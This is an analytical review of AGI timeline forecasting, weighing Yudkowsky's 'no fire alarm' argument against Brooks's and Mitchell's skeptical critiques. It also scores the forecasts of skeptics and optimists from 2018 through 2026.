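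He conceded that people had also said "fifty years" when flight really was fifty years away. He argued that a researcher who can't see how to do something may call it fifty years away whether the solution is two years off or fifty, because the two situations feel the same to the researcher. The estimate is therefore poor evidence that AGI is either close or far away.

Yudkowsky also doubted that much reasoning lay behind the long estimates. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs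 at the time scored between 50 and 60%, and within months one reached about 70%.

Yudkowsky found a similar weakness in a survey of 352 researchers, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Respondents asked about every occupation gave machines an even chance of being able to do them all in 121 years, while those asked about every task said 44 years. Yudkowsky thought that people were inventing numbers. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap, because the first group had already estimated when machines could do four particular jobs, and then one job that they expected to last especially long, before giving their final answer. Either way, a forecast that changes by 77 years depending on how the question is asked is of little use.

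Grace (2021) later criticised the metaphor, pointing out that real fire alarms often fail to clear a room. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks people usually escape dangers without such a signal, because evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. Her objection weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion that people who wait for more evidence will probably wait until it is too late, though it doesn't affect the history he cites.

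In the MetaFilter thread *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which discussed Yudkowsky's essay, one reader asked whether AI hadn't had "the exact opposite problem", since it had supposedly been ten years away for longer than that reader had been alive. Another complained that Yudkowsky had offered a couple of anecdotes without discussing how typical they were. A third recommended Brooks's recent essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017).

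### Brooks's seven errors

Brooks posted his essay on his blog on 7 September, about a month before Yudkowsky's appeared, so it was not a reply. He also published a version in *MIT Technology Review* on 6 October. He was reacting to what he called hysteria, such as a news story's claim that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. Brooks could find no robots doing that work. He believed that AGI was possible in principle but "far, far further away" than many pundits thought. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still uses the essay to explain why so many AI predictions have turned out wrong.

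Three of Brooks's seven errors have less to do with the date of AGI. "Imagining magic" means crediting a future technology with unlimited powers because nobody knows its limits. "Suitcase words", Minsky's term, are words such as "learn" that carry many meanings. People who hear that a machine learns imagine it learning as they do. The "speed of deployment" error is forgetting how long old equipment stays in use. A van drove itself along 20 kilometres of German motorway in 1987, but thirty years later nobody had deployed self-driving cars on a large scale.

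Brooks discusses the failed predictions under "over and under estimating". He starts from a remark by the futurist Roy Amara that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The US military, for example, began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to aim its bombs, nearly cancelled the programme several times, and did not generally accept its value until the early 2000s. GPS now helps to synchronise the American electricity grid. Most technologies go through one period of inflated hopes, but Brooks thinks AI has gone through several, in the 1960s, in the 1980s and "again now".

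This is a weak basis for a forecast about AGI, because the hopes of the 1980s were mostly for expert systems. Amara's remark also gives no dates. Brooks expected people to underestimate AI in the long run, but he did not say how long that would be.

"Performance versus competence" is Brooks's best explanation of why people misjudge the present. If a stranger tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that the stranger also knows what shape a Frisbee is, whether a person can eat one and whether a three-month-old baby can play. It is sensible to infer this wider competence from a person's performance, but the image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption without being able to answer any of those questions. Anyone who judged them as they would judge a person would greatly overestimate how advanced AI was.

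Under "exponentials", Brooks describes a chart of iPod storage that he once showed to research sponsors at MIT. In 2003, about $400 bought an iPod with 10 gigabytes, and the storage available at that price doubled every year to 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPod that year had 128. Customers stopped asking for more storage once the device could hold their whole music collection. Growth that looks exponential can also run into a physical limit, or it may never have been exponential. Brooks put AI in this last group. He regarded deep learning, which was thirty years in the making, as "an isolated event" from which nobody should extrapolate regular gains of the same size.

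He added that "no one was able to predict it". This admission supports Yudkowsky's argument, because if nobody foresaw the last jump and no law governs how often jumps come, Brooks has good reason to distrust a forecast that AGI is near but no comparable reason to be confident that it is far off.

Brooks used "Hollywood scenarios" to describe the error of imagining one new technology in an otherwise unchanged world. In *Blade Runner*, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot that can pass for human. Brooks thought that people who feared superintelligent machines made the same mistake. "We will not suddenly be surprised," he wrote, because merely annoying machines would come first, then grumpy ones, then belligerent ones, before any truly malevolent ones, and people would adapt along the way.

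Brooks comes closest here to contradicting Yudkowsky, who saw a substantial chance that AGI would come from a secret project that outsiders would notice only when it succeeded. But Yudkowsky mainly predicted that people would disagree about the signs, which they could do even if machines improved steadily over a long period. Brooks also only imagined his series of bad-tempered robots, whereas deep learning was a real advance that, by his own account, had surprised everyone.

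### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, drew the most direct conclusion from the failed predictions. In a November 2018 *New York Times* article, which a journal reprinted as *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019), she said that having seen earlier forecasts of imminent human-level AI fail, she was "certain these latest forecasts will fall short as well". She also cited as evidence programs that played a video game better than any person but played badly when someone changed the background colour.

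Her fuller account is Mitchell (2021), *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, which does not mention Yudkowsky. It opens with the self-driving cars that several companies had promised for 2020, and describes a repeating cycle of AI "springs" and "winters", much like the one Brooks had seen in 1988. Her history simplifies the evidence. For example, she counts Shannon among the optimists because he said in 1961 that something like the robots of science fiction would emerge within 10 or 15 years, but by 1963 he thought machines smarter than people were a long way off.

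Mitchell traces the repeated overconfidence to four fallacies. One is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. *Fortune* had warned of this "first-step fallacy" in 1982. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early critic of machine translation. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress toward the moon. Mitchell's examples include the description of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, as a step toward general intelligence.

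*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, posted on LessWrong, a forum that MIRI created, objects to that example. It accepts that the fallacy is real but calls GPT-3 "kinda general". It roughly guesses that chess is 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 is 1%, which would make GPT-3 a thousand times more general than a chess program and leave it a factor of only a hundred short of general intelligence. The percentages are invented, and placing both programs on one scale assumes the continuum that Mitchell disputes. But it is hard to deny that a program that can write about almost any subject is less narrow than one that plays chess.

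Another fallacy is that what is easy for people is easy for AI and what is hard for people is hard for AI, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. Mitchell thinks people make this mistake because they are unaware of the work their brains do when they see, walk or chat. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains". Mitchell cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's reply that charades, which people find easy, was much harder for AI. Not all researchers had absorbed this lesson by 2016, although the reviewer thinks they already have. That year, the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, either already or soon.

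Drew McDermott named the fallacy of "wishful mnemonics" in 1976, when he complained that a programmer who calls part of a program UNDERSTAND will come to believe that it understands. He suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell applies this to the names of tests. When programs outscored people on a "reading comprehension" test, the press ran headlines saying that computers were better at reading. But such programs could often get the right answers by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, without having the skill the test was named after. Brooks makes much the same complaint about suitcase words, but he commented on a draft of Mitchell's paper, so the two did not work entirely independently.

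Finally, Mitchell rejects the idea that intelligence is all in the brain. Forecasters who accept it can estimate the brain's computing power and expect AGI once computers match it and someone writes the software. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, compared the billions of connections in the biggest networks with the trillions in the brain, and trusted "the hardware people" to close the gap. Mitchell argues that human thought depends on the body, the emotions and social life, so more hardware may not be enough. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) reports that she made a more specific claim in a talk that March, calling it a mistake to think that machine learning can extract common sense from data without substantial interaction with the world.

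The reviewer considers this the weakest part of the paper. He or she argues that engineers could eventually supply the necessary computing power even if the body multiplied it by a hundred, and that a machine need not have emotions and biases just because people do. The point about emotions is strong, but the one about computing power misses Mitchell's more specific claim, which is about what a learner can find out, not how much it has to calculate. A commenter under the review put the case for bodies better by noting that a baby playing with blocks can try one thing, then another, and compare the results.

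### What false alarms can prove

The skeptics' history shows that announcements of AGI are unreliable, but an invented example shows how little follows about the date. Suppose that someone gives a 10% chance to AGI being near and then hears leading researchers announce that it is. If researchers are just as likely to announce this when AGI is far off, the announcement carries no information and the chance stays at 10%. If they make it with probability 0.9 when AGI is near and 0.6 when it is far, the chance rises slightly:

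(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

A more trusting listener, who put the probability of a false announcement at only 0.1, would have raised their estimate to 50%. Learning about the failed predictions should bring that estimate back down to 14%, or to 10% if the announcements are worthless as evidence. The failed predictions should not take anyone below 10%, because that would require researchers to be more likely to announce AGI when it is far off than when it is near, and neither Brooks nor Mitchell argues this.

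The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's cases. If experts are as likely to say "fifty years" when a technology is two years away as when it is fifty years away, hearing that forecast should also leave the estimate at 10%.

Besides listing failed predictions, the skeptics offer a diagnosis of why people keep making the same mistakes. The diagnosis can help in judging when AGI will arrive, because anyone can check whether it fits current systems. If a program writes a good caption but fails every question about the picture, it lacks an ability that AGI would need, regardless of what Simon predicted in 1960. Dreyfus made this kind of case in his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser finds its criticisms of the AI of the time largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote that a digital computer could not do something when he meant a computer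 programmed with the methods of the 1960s, and a diagnosis of one method's faults may not apply to the next. By 2021 Mitchell was less certain than she had been in 2018. She described it as an open question whether larger networks and more data would produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

Both sides also choose cases that suit their argument. Yudkowsky picked two technologies that arrived and quoted what people said about them shortly beforehand. He did not count the technologies that experts correctly called distant. The skeptics collect AI's broken promises and pay less attention to forecasts that were too pessimistic. One reader in the MetaFilter thread remembered that, nearly twenty years earlier, people in AI had doubted that a program would beat even a competent Go player within decades.

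The list of failed AGI predictions has a further bias. Until AGI arrives, every prediction that it would arrive by a date now past counts as a failure, so the list would look just as bad the day before AGI arrived. None of the three writers attempted a fairer test, which would start with many technologies, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and compare what experts said about each with what happened.

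## How the forecasts of skeptics and optimists have turned out, 2018 to 2026

On 1 January 2018, four months after his essay on the seven errors, Brooks published *My Dated Predictions* (2018), a list of checkable forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He predicted that some things would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, some "by" a certain year, and some not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050, when he will be 95. He promised to grade the list every New Year's Day until then.

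### Brooks's dated predictions

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that after eight years his forecasts had held up pretty well but that he had been "a little too optimistic". In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), posted in late July, he dropped the long tables and graded seven more forecasts early. He marked six correct, all of them forecasts that something would happen "no earlier than" a given date. The seventh was that tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, which he conceded was too optimistic. That left 19 open, none due before 2030.

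Brooks's best AI prediction was about the "next big thing" beyond deep learning. He predicted that people would generally agree on what it was between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers on it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became the next big thing in 2023, and the key paper on their design had appeared in June 2017. Brooks admits he had no idea it would be LLMs and was lucky with the year.

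Taken literally, Brooks's forecast has not come true, because LLMs use deep learning. But when a reader objected under the original post that deep learning was not going away, Brooks agreed and said he only expected the excitement to move on to a new "poster child". He said this before he knew the outcome, so it is fair to judge the forecast by this clarification.

Brooks did worse on the question closest to AGI. Below his table he wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly be able to do all sorts of things people do, and that there would be "point solutions for a long, long time to come". He put the field at less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical capability, a number he said he had made up. He may still be right about physical work, but he was wrong about intellectual work within about five years, since a single LLM can translate, write programs and discuss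 almost any subject. He did not grade this passage in either of his 2026 reviews, and his tables have no entry for AGI. The nearest entries are a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog, no earlier than 2048, and one that understands people as a six-year-old does, not before 2050.

Whether Brooks was right about driverless taxis depends on how the service is defined. He said that no major American city would have a driverless service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years ahead of his date. He does not count it, because people still help the cars. Staff in a control centre tell stuck cars what to do, and gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent the control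 centre so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that the cars blocked junctions. Brooks also complains that the cars rarely drop him at his own door.

He has a point, since in 2018 "self-driving" meant driving without any human help. But he does not apply this definition consistently. He also predicted that no driverless service would reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and for that forecast he now counts Waymo's kind of service. Counting it does not hurt that forecast, because Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. If he used the same looser definition for his 2032 forecast, he would have to mark it as wrong or nearly wrong.

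His robotics forecasts have held up better. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could find its way around almost any American home, including steps and clutter, before 2026, and by July 2026 he had still not seen one. He also predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. Suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from a jumbled pile, but he reports very slow progress on hands with fingers. He expected that before 2028 no robot would be able to carry a parcel from a van into a house, and none would be able to help an elderly person with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He called both forecasts correct 18 months early because he saw no real progress towards either ability.

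Delay can never prove a "no earlier than" forecast wrong. For example, Brooks said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he marks the forecast as correct while calling the date "wildly optimistic". He also says that his dates for home robots as products, no earlier than 2030 and 2035, are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated one, although a delay would make those forecasts correct. He seems to treat the dates as estimates of when things will happen, and in that sense he was too optimistic. Nearly all of them are correct as lower limits, but a forecaster can achieve that by naming distant years. Only nine of the 43 entries in the original tables have a "by" date, and just two of those concern an advance in AI or robotics: the "next big thing" and dexterous hands, which he expected by 2040.

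Brooks also scores his own predictions, though not always in his own favour. In 2018 he predicted that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that kept track of long-term context and did not fall into repetitive patterns. He now calls this too optimistic, arguing that LLMs retain nothing beyond the text they are given. But ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since April 2025, and a more generous judge would have counted the prediction as correct.

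### Optimistic forecasts that have fallen due

The executives Brooks was arguing with did far worse. Brooks has kept a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that were current in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count all of them failed. In October 2025, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that the company's robotaxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year, but in November he reduced this to about 60. He had also wanted to start the service in six more cities by the end of the year, but it was not running in any of them.

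Musk has also given dates for AGI, saying in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human the next year or within two years. By April 2026 it was better than the best people at some tasks, but not all. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, includes among its evidence that AI still struggles to run a business. Zuckerberg had described beating people at "general cognition" within ten years as Facebook's goal, and the company had not reached it when the ten years ended in 2025.

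Shane Legg came much closer. In 2008 he forecast that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s. Mitchell's 2021 paper quoted this as an example of the latest wave of optimism, several years before the forecast was due. Legg gave a fuller version on his blog at the end of 2011, a log-normal distribution "with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025". The mode is the most likely year. Because this kind of distribution has a long tail of late dates, its median falls between the mode and the mean, here at about 2027. His forecast therefore gave slightly better than even odds that AGI would not have arrived by the end of 2026.

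In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that there is no generally accepted test. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, and 99.9% when the testers preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

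If AGI means doing roughly the full range of people's intellectual work, Huang's and Brockman's claims were premature, and the short version of Legg's forecast was a little early. It missed by far less than Simon's and Minsky's forecasts, which were off by decades.

Mitchell's favourite example of a recent failed forecast is Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists. She recalled him saying in 2016 that AI would take all their jobs within five years, in an interview recorded in July 2026 for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Hinton actually said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. His advice was bad, but his forecast was about how well machines would read scans, and Mitchell says that AI now beats doctors on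 tests of this. She rightly adds that a job is more than a series of such tasks.

### Which of the skeptics' claims still stand

In his 2017 essay, Brooks wrote that no AI program could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He concluded that AI was a long way from writing AI systems better than people do. He was right about the programs of 2017, but wrong to conclude from their limits that AI had so far to go. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", that AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, although people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. By January 2026, Brooks had acknowledged "real progress" in coding assistants, but he called coding a narrow field.

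Mitchell has been more open about her surprise. She told Quanta's host, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could take AI this far. Strogatz reminded her that about five years earlier she had told him machines could not transfer their brilliance to any other domain. They had been discussing a program that had to relearn an Atari game if someone moved the paddle by a few pixels. Mitchell replied that LLMs are "trained on everything", so she no longer knew how to talk about transfer. The difficulty is real, but her answer also concedes much of her old criticism that AI programs were narrow.

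Melanie Mitchell has also softened her 2021 view that machines must interact with the world to acquire common sense. In March 2026 she told Riley that she was "agnostic" about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thought a body made learning more efficient (Riley 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). She still thought that LLMs lacked adequate "world models", the internal pictures of how things work that help people deal with new situations.

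Her strongest remaining objection is that a high score may not show the ability a test is supposed to measure. One system did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers, but it could still answer them without the diagrams because the wording of the questions correlated with the right answers. LLMs can also write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when asked about it.

Her comparison with chess is less convincing. She asked whether AI's success in pure mathematics might turn out like Deep Blue's victory, which led to little in other fields. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas LLMs were writing essays and computer programs before they solved famous problems in mathematics.

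Robots are still clumsy, as Moravec's paradox would suggest, but they are improving. In January 2026 Brooks complained that humanoid robots had not demonstrated any practical work. Google DeepMind's "Gemini Robotics 2.5" (November 2026) reported that a humanoid running the company's models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines in a proof of concept, with 96% success. This is practical work, though one failure in 25 is a lot for a factory, and a production line is more orderly than a home. In "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?" (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

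Neither result casts doubt on Brooks's 2025 forecast, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. How much this matters for AGI depends on the definition. Brooks uses the term for agents that "operate much like beings in the world", and by that standard AGI may well be far off. Dexterity matters less if AGI means a machine that can do most intellectual work, since it could do that without hands.

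### Forecasts that were too cautious

One of the researchers Yudkowsky questioned in 2017 was very confident that no program would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas within two years. Programs passed 90% in 2019, about when the two years ended. The forecast was roughly right, but programs gained the skill soon after an expert had judged it safely out of reach.

A forecasting tournament in 2022 offers a better test, because the participants gave probabilities in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other subjects, how likely AI was to reach the gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the standard in July 2025.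 Events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, so this result alone proves little. But in a 2025 review, the institute found that both groups had also underestimated progress on other AI tests, the superforecasters by more.

Surveys of researchers have moved in the same direction. In Grace's 2016 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2060, and a repeat in the summer of 2022 produced almost the same date. In late 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers gave 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the date moved from 2164 to 2116. The two answers were still 69 years apart, but the questions stayed the same between surveys, so the shift suggests that progress had surprised researchers.

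Predicted dates for AGI have moved both earlier and later. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that expectations of AGI soon spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length before answering. In the second half of the year, forecasts put AGI further away than they had before those models came out. 80,000 Hours noted in an update that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. AI improved throughout this period, so much of the swing must have come from how people interpreted the evidence.

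### Whether an alarm has sounded

Yudkowsky's claim that only AGI itself would make everyone agree it was near is also a forecast, and events in 2026 have tested it. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

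These people have seen more of the most advanced systems than almost anyone else, and Yudkowsky had argued that the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows. But they also have commercial interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", accusing the companies of seeking rules that would serve themselves, according to "AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026). An outsider can't easily tell whether they are acting on what they know, on commercial interest, or on both.

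The skeptics did not change their minds either. Four days after the employees' letter, Brooks published *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He argues that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically takes another twenty or more to spread, and that reshaping the economy takes over fifty. When a reader suggested that these cycles might be getting shorter with AI, Brooks replied that everyone in his examples had also believed "this time is different". But his argument is mainly about adoption, and AGI could exist for years before most businesses used it.

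In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. Riley told Mitchell that cognitive scientists do not take Yudkowsky seriously. Mitchell answered that science fiction had primed people to take extreme scenarios more seriously than they perhaps should, and that the disagreement within AI showed how uncertain things were.

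Yudkowsky's claim has therefore held up so far. Some well-informed people say that AGI is here, others want to slow down before it comes, and others think it is a long way off. But the claim is safe, like a "no earlier than" forecast, because a few prominent dissenters are enough to keep it true. He also worried that people would wait for agreement before acting, but the employees and heads of the laboratories spoke up without it, which is closer to what Grace had expected.
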